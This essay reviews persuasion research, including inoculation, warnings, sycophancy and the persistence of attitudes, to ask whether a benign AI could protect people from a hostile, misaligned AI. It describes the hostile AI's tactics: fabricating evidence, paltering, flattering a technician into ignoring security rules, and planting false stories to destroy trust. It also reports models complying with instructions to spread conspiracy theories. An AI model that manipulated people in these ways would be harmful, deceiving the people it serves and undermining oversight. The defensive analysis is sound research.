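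### Arguments that people have already heard

When an experiment finds that a message has no effect, the participants may have already met the argument and changed their minds before the experiment, rather than being hard to persuade. Druckman and Thomas Leeper called this "pretreatment" in *Learning More from Political Communication Experiments* (2012). They demonstrated it in one study where they controlled what people saw beforehand and another where people had met the arguments in ordinary life.

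Suppose an argument moves people 10 points the first time they hear it and not at all after that. If 70% of the participants have already heard it, an experiment will find an average effect of 3 points. If everyone has heard it, the experiment will find no effect, even though the argument has already moved each of them 10 points. A different argument could still move them.

This gives a second explanation for Kalla and Broockman's estimate that American election campaigns have an average effect of zero. Perhaps the voters had firm opinions, in which case a hostile AI would struggle to persuade them too. But if they had already heard every argument, we can't infer much from their resistance to one more leaflet about how they would respond to something new. Either would produce an average effect of zero.

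Pretreatment is a problem for a party that arrives early. By the time a hostile AI appears, people will have heard the benign AI's best arguments many times, and repeating them will mostly restore effects that have faded. The hostile AI's arguments will be new, and it won't run out of new facts if it can invent them. In the first conspiracy experiment, participants rated the misleading AI 6.15 out of 10 for telling them things they hadn't heard before, and the AI that argued against the theory 5.14.

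The benign AI could try to use up the hostile AI's arguments by presenting them first, but without an effective answer to them, it would be helping the hostile AI persuade people. Inoculation is meant to avoid this by weakening the arguments before people hear them.

### What a correction leaves behind

Even a correction that people accept may not remove all the effects of a false claim. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. In an experiment reported in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, 1994), people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report said that oil paint and gas cylinders had been stored in a closet, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Many readers who remembered the correction still used the paint and gas to explain details of the fire, such as why there was so much smoke.

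The effect was weaker when the correction also offered another cause, such as arson. Without another cause, readers had a gap in their account of the fire that the discredited cause still fitted. Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky combined 32 studies in 2020 and found that corrections, on average, nearly but not entirely eliminated the effect of misinformation.

This seems to conflict with the conspiracy experiments, where corrected belief fell below its starting point. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after a conversation with GPT-4o, then fell to 10% after the correction. But this rating measures belief in the claim itself, whereas Johnson and Seifert tested whether people still used the claim in their reasoning. Someone could give up the theory about aircraft and still be a little more suspicious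 of the next government announcement.

Costello and colleagues found that arguing for one conspiracy theory had the side effect of increasing belief in others that never came up in the conversation. Participants' trust in AI also rose, by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale among those the AI had misled and by 0.37 among the rest. The researchers took both measurements before the correction, so nobody knows whether it also reversed these changes.

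Continued influence would be most useful to a hostile AI that wanted to ruin people's trust in a benign one. Suppose it tells a man that his assistant has been selling his medical records. He checks and finds that this is false, but he may still hesitate the next time the assistant asks about his health. Johnson and Seifert's result suggests that simply denying the story would be a poor defence. The assistant would do better to show him who invented it and why.

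### Whether true claims have an advantage

If true claims were reliably more persuasive than false ones, a benign AI could still succeed even if it were late, outnumbered or less skilled. This advantage might also offset the asymmetric persuasion that worried Christiano.

Costello and colleagues found no consistent advantage of this kind when the AI could lie. Their fourth experiment used four models that were among the most advanced at the time, with the developers' ordinary safeguards in place. When the researchers told the models to promote the conspiracy theories and allowed them to invent evidence, this happened:

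| Model | Conversations in which it tried to promote the theory | Average change in belief (points) | False claims, as a share of its claims for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 | 3.6% |

When told to argue against the theories instead, Claude reduced belief by 17.1 points, Grok by 18.5 and Gemini by 25.3. So two of the three models that usually obeyed were slightly better at misleading people than at correcting them, and the third was better at correcting them. Among these three, the model that lied least raised belief most. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but Hackenburg and colleagues also found that false claims added little to persuasion.

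Persuasion did favour the truth when the AI had to be accurate. In the third experiment, the researchers told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its arguments for conspiracy theories then raised belief by 4.55 points, down from 11.9 in the previous experiment, while its arguments against them still lowered belief by about the same amount, 11 points. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, the model didn't. Often it began presenting the facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in these conversations fell by 14.4 points.

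By rough arithmetic, the conversations in which the model didn't try to promote the theory account for a little under half of the total drop, and weaker arguments account for the rest. When the model did try, it still had 64% of its usual effect.

A model can also mislead people without saying anything false, by selecting suggestive facts, leaving out their context and arranging them so that the listener draws the wrong conclusion. Researchers call this "paltering". In the second experiment, the most accurate quarter of the misleading conversations, where someone checking each claim separately would find few errors, raised belief by 11.5 points, about as much as the average misleading conversation.

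The results for GPT-5.2 and for the accuracy instruction are reassuring about people misusing ordinary AI models, but they are less relevant to a misaligned AI, which would have no reason to follow an instruction to be accurate. The first experiment's retrained GPT-4o, which had almost no safeguards, more closely resembles such an AI, and there the truth had no advantage on average.

In that experiment, the AI changed belief by 40 points or more in 16% of people when it argued against a conspiracy theory but in only 7% when it argued for one, a difference that the averages hide. The misleading AI more often persuaded people that the theory might have some truth to it, while the honest AI more often persuaded them to abandon it. If people act only after a large change of mind, this favours the benign AI. But if the guards respond like people who are unsure about a conspiracy theory, the misleading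 AI would still greatly change the minds of 7% of the 200 guards, or 14 people.

The truth had a clearer advantage in what people were willing to share. Participants in the fourth experiment wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they were to publish it. After an AI argued against the theory, the proportion who would publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would publish one opposing it rose by 22.2 points. When Claude and Grok promoted the theories, they increased support in posts by less than 9 points, even though they changed private belief by more than 20. When the models followed their instructions, arguing against a theory changed sharing about three times as much as arguing for it.

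Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. If real posts follow the same pattern, false beliefs will spread less easily from person to person than true ones, and a hostile AI will have to persuade more of its supporters directly. That would make it harder to build a public movement. This caution wouldn't stop a technician from giving away a password in private, because she wouldn't be sharing the falsehood with an audience.

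A persuader's sincerity might matter separately from whether its claims are true. Carro and colleagues asked language models for their positions on questions that have no factual answer before having them argue both sides. The models won more often when they defended their own positions. But when another model compared the arguments directly, it rated those made against the models' own positions as better. Even if the first result holds for human listeners, it would not handicap a hostile AI that sincerely believed what it was saying.

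### When competition brings out the facts

Economists have a more optimistic argument, that competition between persuaders brings out the truth. In *Competition in Persuasion* (2017), Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica consider several persuaders who each choose what evidence a listener will see. They show that if each persuader can add any further evidence on its own, competition never leaves the listener less informed than collusion would, whatever the persuaders want. Without that condition, competition can make the listener better or worse informed.

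Suppose 30 of every 100 new AI systems are safe, and a technician gives a system access only if she thinks it is at least 50% likely to be safe. With no other evidence, she refuses them all. A promoter who wants as many systems admitted as possible designs a test that all 30 safe systems pass, along with 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. Half of the 60 systems that pass are safe, so she admits all 60, even though she knows exactly how the test works. If a benign AI then publishes a test that only the safe systems pass, she admits just those 30. The promoter can't prevent this, because it can add evidence but can't remove it.

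The order of the tests makes no difference here, so the benign AI could arrive last and still protect the technician completely. But this result depends on strong assumptions. The persuaders can choose which test to run but can't falsify the outcome, and the technician calculates the odds correctly. The benign AI must also be able to find out which systems are unsafe, and she must hear from it before she decides.

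A hostile AI that invents test results violates the first assumption, and people who can't check claims during a conversation will often not meet the second. The third depends on how well anyone can inspect an AI system for hidden aims. The corrections in the conspiracy experiments worked under near-ideal conditions, because the second AI had a complete record of the deception and reached people before they had acted. In the Arup fraud, nobody who knew the truth had a chance to speak before the transfers went out.

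## Can people be made resistant before the hostile message arrives?

In a fraud like the one at Arup, any defence has to be in place before the call begins. Inoculation is the most direct attempt to put such a defence in people's minds. It aims to lower their persuadability, *k* in the updating rule, for misleading messages they have not yet received.

The psychologist William McGuire proposed in 1961 that people could be made resistant to persuasion in advance, much as vaccines protect against disease. He focused on truisms, such as the advice to brush your teeth after every meal, which people accept without ever hearing an argument against them. People have no practice defending these beliefs, so the first argument they hear against one can weaken it a lot.

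McGuire's method combines a threat with practised refutation. The threat comes from learning that a belief is open to attack, which gives the person a reason to prepare. She practises refutation by working out what is wrong with a weakened form of the attack. A trainer might tell a technician that thieves will call posing as auditors, then play her a clumsy example and ask her to find the flaws.

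Giving people more reasons for what they already believe protects them less than inoculation does, as Komissarov explains in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026). A benign AI that only repeated true claims would therefore be using the weaker method. A 2010 meta-analysis by John Banas and Stephen Rains confirmed that inoculation works in a range of settings. It also found "umbrella protection", meaning that people resisted arguments the training had never mentioned. A benign AI would need this, since it can't list all of a hostile AI's arguments in advance.

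Researchers at Cambridge have since moved from training people against particular arguments to training them against techniques that many misleading messages share, such as emotional language and false dilemmas. In their online game Bad News, players invent and spread fake news. The researchers also showed 90-second training videos to about 5.4 million YouTube users, at roughly five cents a view.

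### How quickly the training wears off

Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough test of how long inoculation lasts. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* reports five preregistered experiments with 11,759 people, using a text, the Bad News game and videos.

In the text experiment, people estimated what percentage of climate scientists have concluded that humans are changing the climate (the right answer is 97%). They then read a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree. The average estimate fell from 84% to 80% among people without training, but rose from 85% to 92% among those who had just read an inoculation message. That message also told them about the scientific consensus, so part of this result is because their current beliefs changed, not because they became harder to persuade.

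The table gives the difference between trained and untrained people in standard deviations, a measure of how much individuals typically vary. People in the booster groups had a second, sometimes shorter, session after eight or nine days.

| Training | At once | After 8–9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text on climate science | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
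| Bad News game | 0.78 | 0.24 (could be zero) | Not detectable | Not detectable |
| Video on emotional language | 0.30 | – | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The text kept about 38% of its effect after a month, close to the share of a chatbot's persuasion that lasts that long. This kind of protection therefore seems to fade about as fast as the persuasion it protects against. The later figures are less certain, though, because almost half of the people due to return after a month didn't.

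The video result is also less secure than the table suggests. The experiment with the 29-day test was large (2,220 people), but Maertens and colleagues write that the video effects lost significance within two weeks without a booster.

How well people remembered the training best predicted whether it still worked. After 29 days, the effect was 0.44 for people who saw a booster video explaining the technique again and 0.26 for those whose video only reminded them of the danger. The reminder also didn't measurably increase their motivation to resist. The threat in McGuire's theory may get people to pay attention the first time, but frightening them again does little unless they also relearn how the technique works.

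### Doubting lies or doubting everything

A person who distrusts every message will reject more false ones, so believing less fake news doesn't show that she has learned to recognise it. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) makes this its main criticism of the game Bad News and of Go Viral!, a similar game about COVID-19. The paper re-analyses five published papers using signal detection theory, which separates discrimination (how well someone tells true from false) from response bias (how readily she calls anything true).

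Suppose a reader accepts 90% of true headlines and 60% of false ones, then becomes warier of all headlines and accepts only 80% of the true ones. If her impressions of true and false headlines follow two bell curves of equal width, she will now accept about 43% of the false ones. She is no better at telling them apart than before, although her judgement seems to have improved because her acceptance of false headlines fell by 17 percentage points and her acceptance of true ones by only 10.

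Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found this kind of shift. Compared with playing Tetris or doing nothing, the games improved discrimination by 0.08 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero, but increased people's tendency to answer "false" by 0.41. Two of the original papers had left true headlines out of their main analysis. Another used true headlines that almost everybody already knew, such as Donald Trump's wish for a wall on the Mexican border, which training was unlikely to make people doubt.

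Other teams then tested the game. In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023) report four replications by groups of psychology students, who included more true tweets than the original experiment had. Bad News reduced belief in the true tweets as much, or almost as much, as in the false ones. *Re-examining the bad news game*, a preregistered test with Indian headlines and participants, found no significant change in people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones or in their overall tendency to judge headlines true or false.

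Supporters of inoculation have replied with much more data. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, applied the same theory to 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that both games and videos improved discrimination without making people more suspicious overall. As Stafford points out in *Helping people spot misinformation*, these were the supporters' own experiments. The result may still be right, and pooling so many experiments can reveal a gain too small for a single one to detect. But the student replications and the Indian test are more independent, and neither found a clear gain.

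Recognising a technique may not be enough. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 7,286 people in which training against emotional manipulation helped participants spot it, but made them better at telling true from false only if they were also prompted to think about accuracy. Honest messages can be emotional too, so someone who had learned to distrust alarming language might hesitate when a benign AI urgently warned her that a thief was emptying her bank account.

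### What general suspicion costs the honest side

This dispute matters for pre-emption because a benign AI depends on people's persuadability as much as a hostile one does. In the Lanchester model, two sides with equal persuasion rates end up with half the people each. If training halves only the hostile side's rate, the benign side's long-run share rises to 67%. If it halves both rates, the long-run share stays at 50% and takes twice as long to reach.

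Delay helps whichever side is ahead. If most people trust the benign AI when the training starts, general suspicion helps it keep their trust longer. But anyone the hostile AI has already misled will also be slower to accept a correction.

Inoculation therefore gives the benign AI a lasting advantage only if it is selective. The best evidence for selectivity is the disputed gain in discrimination, which concerns posts and headlines. *AI Watchdog* notes that it is unclear whether such training carries over to a conversation, where a chatbot can mix manipulation with real help and the person has to respond in real time.

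### Labels, warnings and disclosed motives

Three research projects in 2026 tested whether short notices can keep chatbots from changing people's opinions. These notices are more like the threat McGuire used than the refutation he had people practise.

The simplest notice tells users that the chatbot is an AI. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know this. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether knowing it makes people harder to persuade. They had 1,500 British adults rate one of 60 policies from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a chatbot that argued for it. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra.

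People who saw a prominent AI label moved 13.1 points towards the chatbot's position, compared with 12.6 points for people who saw no notice. The experiment was large enough to rule out a label effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Almost everyone who saw the label remembered it, but few would have learned anything new from it, since at least 98% of people in every group knew they had talked with an AI.

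Another group saw the same label along with the chatbot's actual instructions, which named the position it would argue for and its method, and told it to hide its aim. This group moved 6.3 points, about half as far. They reported arguing back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative. The disclosure had an estimated protective effect on all 60 issues, although Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had picked issues on which chatbots were already known to be persuasive.

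The disclosure worked because it was true, and a misaligned AI has no reason to give a true one. Disclosure would also hurt an honest campaign, because people who saw the instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and wanted stronger penalties for it. If a benign AI disclosed its aims and its rate of persuasion fell by half, while a hostile AI lied about its aims and its rate stayed the same, the benign side would end up with 33% of the people under the Lanchester model.

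A warning that doesn't rely on the persuader's honesty would avoid this problem. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested such a warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. It told people that language models can sound confident while being inaccurate or presenting only one side of an issue, and that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate.

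In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5, and some of them also learned which side the model would take. Across both experiments, warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48%, with a statistical range of 37% to 60%. Telling people the model's side made no detectable difference. This is encouraging because a benign AI could give the general warning without knowing the hostile system's plans.

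The size of the reduction depends on how one averages the results. It averaged 2.06 points, about a quarter of the average 8.42-point change among people who saw no warning, though the two averages may weight the experiments differently. The percentage could also be too low. The models argued against each person's starting view unless it was near the middle, so some people may have drifted towards the middle for reasons unrelated to the conversation. A warning couldn't have prevented that part of the change.

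Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in people's trust in generative AI, which they take as a sign that the warning was at least partly selective. But they didn't test whether the warning also made people resist an AI that was giving them a balanced account or correcting a false belief. Everything in the warning is also true of benign systems, since someone can prompt those to persuade too. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

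People who know that a chatbot may be selling something can still fail to notice when it does. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 61% of shoppers chose a sponsored product when a chatbot had instructions to promote them, compared with 22% using ordinary search. Even with an explicit warning and "Sponsored" labels beside the promoted items, nearly two in three failed to identify which products the chatbot had promoted.

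### When the persuader agrees with you

Warnings were least effective against flattery. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict in their lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat whatever they had done as reasonable and justified. Some people saw no label, some saw a label saying only that the chatbot was an AI, and others saw a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. Some of these warnings added that such agreement had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

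Both versions of the flattery warning lowered people's trust in the chatbot and their inclination to use it again by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. Neither reliably changed how strongly people believed they were in the right, or how willing they were to apologise and make amends. The warnings could still have had a small benefit, since the results are consistent with a reduction of up to 0.20 standard deviations in people's belief that they were right. The experiment had no chatbot that disagreed with people, so it couldn't measure what share of the flattery's influence the warnings removed.

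Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that disclosure was not significantly less effective among people who already favoured the policy. They were testing whether warnings work only when a message contradicts what people already think, which gives them a reason to argue back. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest instead that flattery works by making people feel understood, and their labels did not remove that feeling.

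If they are right, a hostile AI that befriends people instead of debating them could avoid much of the resistance that warnings produce. It might tell the technician that her employer undervalues her and that her own judgement is better than the security rules. She could suspect flattery and still feel that the AI had a point.

### How much persuadability is left

The evidence suggests that a good warning makes people between a quarter and a half less persuadable by a chatbot's political arguments that same day. A plain AI label has roughly no effect, and warnings about flattery have too little effect for a large experiment to detect. None of the three projects measured people's views again later, so any estimate of how long the protection lasts must come from older research on inoculation.

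Suppose a warning cuts *k* from 0.3 to 0.15, and its protection fades like that of the climate text, with 38% left after a month. By then *k* is back to 0.24. Without a warning, five hostile messages lower a fully confident person's confidence to 0.17. The same drop takes eleven messages right after the warning and between six and seven a month later. With a booster as effective as the one for the climate text, it would take about eight.

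The benign side could keep *k* lower by repeating the training, as long as people kept paying attention to it. Maertens and colleagues expect repetition to strengthen memory and slow forgetting, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that people may get used to a disclosure they see often. Both could be true, since a lesson that makes people practise is harder to ignore than a banner. Timing also matters. *AI Watchdog* cites brain-imaging research in which people disregarded warnings more often when the warnings interrupted another task, so a skilled caller would keep the technician busy.

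Making people half as persuadable would help a lot in an election, where the hostile side needs to win over large numbers. It would help less with the 200 guards. Even on the generous assumption that halving the change in a guard's opinion also halves the 1% chance that he gives in, an attacker who tries all 200 would still have a 63% chance of getting through, down from 87%.

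## Do some beliefs, loyalties and distrusts last for decades?

Opinions formed in a single conversation with a chatbot mostly fade within months. But many people vote at sixty much as they did at thirty, buy the brands they grew up with, or refuse to deal with someone who lied to them years ago. If an early persuader could create attitudes that last this long, a newcomer couldn't win people back just by talking to them.

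### The years when party leanings form

*Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change* (Krosnick and Alwin, 1989) tested two ideas about how openness to attitude change varies with age. The first is that people are very open to change in late adolescence and early adulthood, after which their openness drops steeply and stays low. The second is that people become gradually more resistant throughout their lives. The study estimated how stable political attitudes were at different ages, using surveys that interviewed the same American voters more than once between 1956 and 1980. The results favoured the first idea.

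In the updating rule, *k* therefore falls in early adulthood no matter who has been talking to the person. This supports the pre-emption argument, because whoever reaches people before *k* falls has an advantage over whoever comes later.

*Opening "Openness to Change"* tests whether young adults change more only because more happens to them, such as leaving home and making new friends. It uses Watergate, the scandal that ended Richard Nixon's presidency in 1974, and finds that young adults were more sensitive to the scandal even with exposure to it held constant. Penny Visser and Krosnick later reported that persuadability rises again in old age, which would give a latecomer another chance to persuade people.

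Ghitza, Gelman and Auerbach (2021), in *The Great Society, Reagan's Revolution, and Generations of Presidential Voting*, estimated how much events at each age affect how Americans vote for the rest of their lives. They treated a voter's leaning as a running tally:

tally at age *a* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>*a*</sub>*x*<sub>*a*</sub>

Here *x*<sub>*i*</sub> measures how well things were going for the Republicans when the voter was *i* years old. It is the president's approval rating minus 50%, with the sign reversed if the president was a Democrat. The weight *w*<sub>*i*</sub> is how much events at that age count.

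A model fitted to 215,693 survey responses from 1960 to 2016 estimates how much political events at each age shape a person's party preference. Events in early childhood count for almost nothing. Events between the ages of 14 and 24 count the most, nearly three times as much as later ones, and the effect reaches zero at around 60. A generation's preferred party is almost fixed by the time its members are 40.

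Researchers have argued for decades about whether such patterns come from growing older or from belonging to a generation. Statistics alone can't settle this, because a voter's age and birth year together determine the year of the election. Ghitza and colleagues avoid the problem by using measured approval ratings in place of birth years, so their answer depends on how well approval ratings capture what impressed people. When they plotted white voters' choices by birth year instead of age, the peaks and dips lined up across five elections from 2000 to 2016, which supports their answer. The pattern is less than half as strong among minority voters.

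Even these leanings can shift. White Americans born in 1952 grew up in the strongly pro-Democratic 1960s, but about 25 years of mostly pro-Republican events then brought their estimated leaning back to roughly neutral. They still voted 5 to 10 percentage points more Democratic than white Americans born in 1968.

Suppose each year from age 14 to 24 shapes a voter's party loyalty three times as much as each later year. If events in those 11 years favoured one party, it would take 33 years of equally strong events favouring the other party to cancel them, by which time the voter would be 57. A newcomer who had to wait that long would have little reason to try to win the voter over.

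But the tally is made up of wars, recessions and presidencies, not messages. Campaign messages seem to have almost no effect on the same voters' choices in general elections. A benign AI probably couldn't create this kind of leaning by arguing for itself, and would have to perform well for years while young people watched.

### What a regime leaves behind

The Nazi government tried to give a generation lasting beliefs. Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, looked for the effects in surveys from 1996 and 2006, which asked Germans seven questions about Jews. They defined committed antisemites as people who gave one of the two most hostile answers, on a seven-point scale, to each of three questions. About 10% of people born in the 1930s met this definition. After allowing for education and other differences, their rate was 5.8 percentage points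 higher than everyone else's, which was 3.6%.

Half a century of democratic government, with schools and laws that opposed those beliefs, had not removed the difference. This is much harder to reconcile with the view that people can be won back at any time than any of the chatbot experiments are.

Besides being young under the Nazis, this group lived through bombing, defeat and occupation as children. But wartime hardship doesn't obviously explain why the effect was largest in places where antisemitic parties had done well between 1890 and 1912. The regime had most success where families and neighbours already agreed with it. Each additional 10 percentage points of support for those parties goes with an increase in committed antisemitism of about 4.4 points in the 1930s generation, compared with about 0.4 points in other generations, which could be chance.

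Voigtländer and Voth think schools and youth organisations caused most of the effect. Places with more radio subscribers, cinema seats or Nazi party members did not show a larger effect. But the evidence for schools is indirect, because Nazi schooling was the same everywhere, so there was no region without it for comparison.

The effect was limited. About nine in ten people born in the 1930s did not meet the strict definition of a committed antisemite. Averaged across all seven questions, that generation's answers were only 0.35 points more hostile on the seven-point scale. Nobody ran the same survey in 1945, so it is impossible to say how many people gave up such beliefs after the war and how many never held them.

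Some of the hostility passed to people the regime never taught. Places with especially many committed antisemites in the 1930s generation also had especially many among people born after 1975. In an earlier paper, *(Re-) Shaping Hatred* (2012), Voigtländer and Voth found evidence that parents pass such attitudes to their children. They have also found, according to VoxEU's *Hatred transformed*, that towns that attacked their Jewish residents during the Black Death were still more antisemitic than others in the 1920s and 1930s.

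East Germany is a less extreme case. East Germans lived under Communism from 1945 to 1990. In *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2005) used surveys from 1997 and 2002 to compare East and West Germans' views on how much the state should do for people. East Germans wanted more from the state, especially the older ones, who had spent longer under Communism. The two groups' views were becoming more alike, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that the difference would disappear in one to two generations.

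That estimate now looks optimistic. *Good Bye Lenin Revisited* (2023) added a survey from 2017. In 1997, East Germans were about 15 to 18 percentage points more likely than West Germans to say that the state should provide financial security for groups such as the sick, the old and the unemployed. The difference narrowed by 4 to 7 points over the next five years, but much more slowly after that on most questions. At the 2002–2017 rate, views about the unemployed would converge by 2025, but views about the sick would not converge until 2115.

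Most of the later narrowing came from younger people replacing older ones. On average, the views of people who had already formed them did not converge significantly further after 2002. Even people born after reunification were more likely to favour a strong state if their parents had lived in the East.

Part of the difference may reflect higher unemployment in the East. People in areas with high unemployment have reason to want a generous state, and allowing for local unemployment reduced the estimated 1997 effect by about a quarter to a third. People who disliked state control may also have left before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, so those who remained were already different. But that wouldn't easily explain why people who had lived longer under Communism tended to hold stronger views.

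The East German case doesn't fully support either side of the pre-emption debate. A view that the Communist state taught and practised has outlived it by decades, but the state lost its people within months. Similarly, a benign AI could leave users with lasting ideas about what an assistant should do for them and still lose those users to a newcomer that promised to do it better.

### Brands that people take with them

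Brand loyalty is a better test of whether one party can keep the benefit. Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow (2012), in *The evolution of brand preferences*, studied packaged goods in the United States, where a brand that leads in one region may trail in another. They compared what households bought with where the members had lived. Neighbours use the same shops and see the same prices and advertisements, so if one grew up elsewhere and still favours that region's brands, the preference probably dates from before the move.

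Bronnenberg and colleagues found that brand preferences explained 40% of the geographic variation in market shares, and that experiences from 50 years earlier still mattered. They calculated that these preferences create large barriers for new firms and can explain why early leaders stay ahead.

By the same figures, much of the gap depends on present conditions. Suppose a brand has 70% of sales in one region and 30% in another. If preferences account for 40% of this gap, or 16 points, current conditions such as prices, availability and advertising account for the other 24. A typical household that moved from the first region to the second would therefore be expected to cut the brand's share of its purchases from 70% to 46% fairly soon, and to take decades to reach 30%.

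People who move may differ from people who stay, and the data don't make clear why the old preference lasts. Bronnenberg and colleagues' slides list habit, learning, advertising and the influence of other people as possible causes. If habit is the main cause, the loyalty should transfer poorly to a one-time decision, such as whether to give a stranger access to a server. People also lose little by sticking with a familiar brand of coffee when the alternatives are about as good, but a hostile AI may offer something that the familiar assistant refuses to provide.

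### Whether distrust lasts longer than trust

Distrust can outlive the people who first had reason for it. *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa* (Nunn and Wantchekon, 2011) combines a 2005 survey of Africans with estimates of how many people slave traders shipped from each ethnic group between 1400 and 1900. People whose ancestors' groups had lost more members to the trade were less trusting. Slavers first relied mainly on raids and wars, but later people also began to kidnap others or trick them into slavery, including their own friends and relatives. Nunn and Wantchekon suggest that a culture of mistrust developed in response.

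The cause could have run the other way if communities with little mutual trust had been more willing to sell their neighbours. To address this, the researchers used the distance between each group's historic home and the coast, because groups closer to the coast were more exposed to the trade for reasons unrelated to how trusting they were. The result held up, although distance from the coast could have affected trust in other ways, and the researchers ran several checks for this.

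The slave trade may have left behind weak courts and governments, which give people good reason to be wary today. To test this, Nunn and Wantchekon compared people who no longer live where their ancestors did. People who move leave local institutions behind but keep the beliefs they learned from their families. Nunn and Wantchekon found that most of the effect came from beliefs, norms and values that people carry with them. Nobody alive in 2005 had been a victim of the trade, so families must have passed the mistrust on.

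On a much smaller scale, *Promises and Lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) tested in a laboratory whether trust recovers after someone abuses it. Participants repeatedly decided whether to trust a partner who at first behaved badly. Consistently trustworthy behaviour restored trust if the partner had only acted selfishly, but trust never fully recovered if the partner had also deceived them, even when the partner promised to change, apologised and then behaved just as well. Promises sped up recovery, but less so when the partner had already lied.

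"Never" here means within one experiment, and a few rounds with a stranger differ from years with a familiar assistant. The difference between selfishness and deception is still informative because the partner's actions were otherwise the same.

Distrust might outlast trust because people who distrust a source stop collecting the evidence that could change their minds. Suppose an honest assistant makes a visible mistake in 5% of its answers, and anyone whose first answer is wrong leaves for good. Fifty of every 1,000 users will leave without learning that it is right 95% of the time. Users correct misplaced trust faster. If a bad assistant gets half its answers visibly wrong, only about 3% of users will see five answers without noticing an error. This correction fails if a hostile system behaves well until it has what it needs, as Jia Tan did.

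A benign AI may not be able to protect people by making them permanently distrust hostile systems, because a hostile AI can escape that distrust by changing its name. Lasting distrust does more harm to a benign AI, which depends on people recognising it, so a hostile AI could gain a lot by exposing a single real lie by its rival. If Schweitzer and colleagues' result holds for AI systems, a benign AI should avoid deceiving its users even when a small deception would protect them.

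Distrust with no particular target would persist after a change of name. The mistrust that Nunn and Wantchekon describe is of this kind, because it extends to people who had no part in the slave trade. But such distrust would protect people from a hostile AI only by making them suspicious of everyone, including anyone who tried to warn them.

### What a new AI system could copy

Most of these attitudes began early in life and grew through years of exposure. The people around the young person usually shared them, and opposing influences were weak or absent. An AI tutor could provide some of these conditions. A child might spend more time talking with it than any teacher could give to one pupil, and it could stay with her from primary school to her first job. Nobody has yet grown from early childhood to adulthood with a conversational AI, so there is no evidence about how long its influence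 would last.

Time is a serious obstacle. Suppose that the 200 guards are evenly spread between the ages of 25 and 64, and that a benign AI starts keeping company today with everyone aged 14 or younger. The first guard who had its company throughout their formative years will start work in 11 years, and it will take 30 years before half of the guards have had it. If a hostile AI could appear within a few years, almost all the guards it meets will have had their formative years before AI assistants existed.

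Some of those adults may be hard to persuade for reasons unrelated to AI. That could help protect them from a hostile system, but it would equally limit what a benign one could teach them now.

The Nazi regime also had powers that an AI company lacks. It controlled every school, made its youth organisation compulsory and silenced its opponents. AI companies compete, and parents and teachers can contradict what an AI tells a child. A benign AI could hardly remove these rival influences to secure children's loyalty.

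Identity might be a more acceptable route. Some people think of themselves as careful engineers or members of a profession that doesn't cut corners, and colleagues and institutions support that self-image throughout their careers. A benign AI could encourage such commitments. Because the commitments would depend on the profession as well as the AI, they would be sturdier, but the AI would not control them.

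### Who and what remains persuadable

Even when attitudes last for decades, a population remains open to new influence because new people keep joining it. If adults' ages are evenly spread between 18 and 77, a third of them will be new after 20 years. Later generations of Germans were less antisemitic than those who grew up under Nazi rule. Fisher (2025) finds that Americans born since 1973 have begun their adult lives voting considerably more Democratic than older generations. Parents pass on some of their beliefs, but anyone who wants to keep a population's trust still has to win over each generation.

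Adults of different ages also sometimes change their beliefs together. Macmillan Learning's *Young Adults' Social-Political Beliefs Differ From Those of Their Elders. Why?* reports that most Americans, whatever their age, have become more accepting of same-sex marriage over the past half-century. It also reports that people's attitudes generally change more between 15 and 25 than between 55 and 65. Averages over many attitudes can therefore hide a large change in one of them.

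A more serious limit for pre-emption is that a fixed opinion covers only its own subject. A woman who has voted for the same party for forty years may have no settled view about whether the caller on her screen really works for her bank, and her voting history does not lower *k* for that question. Because a hostile AI's requests would often be new, many people would have no old opinion to protect them.

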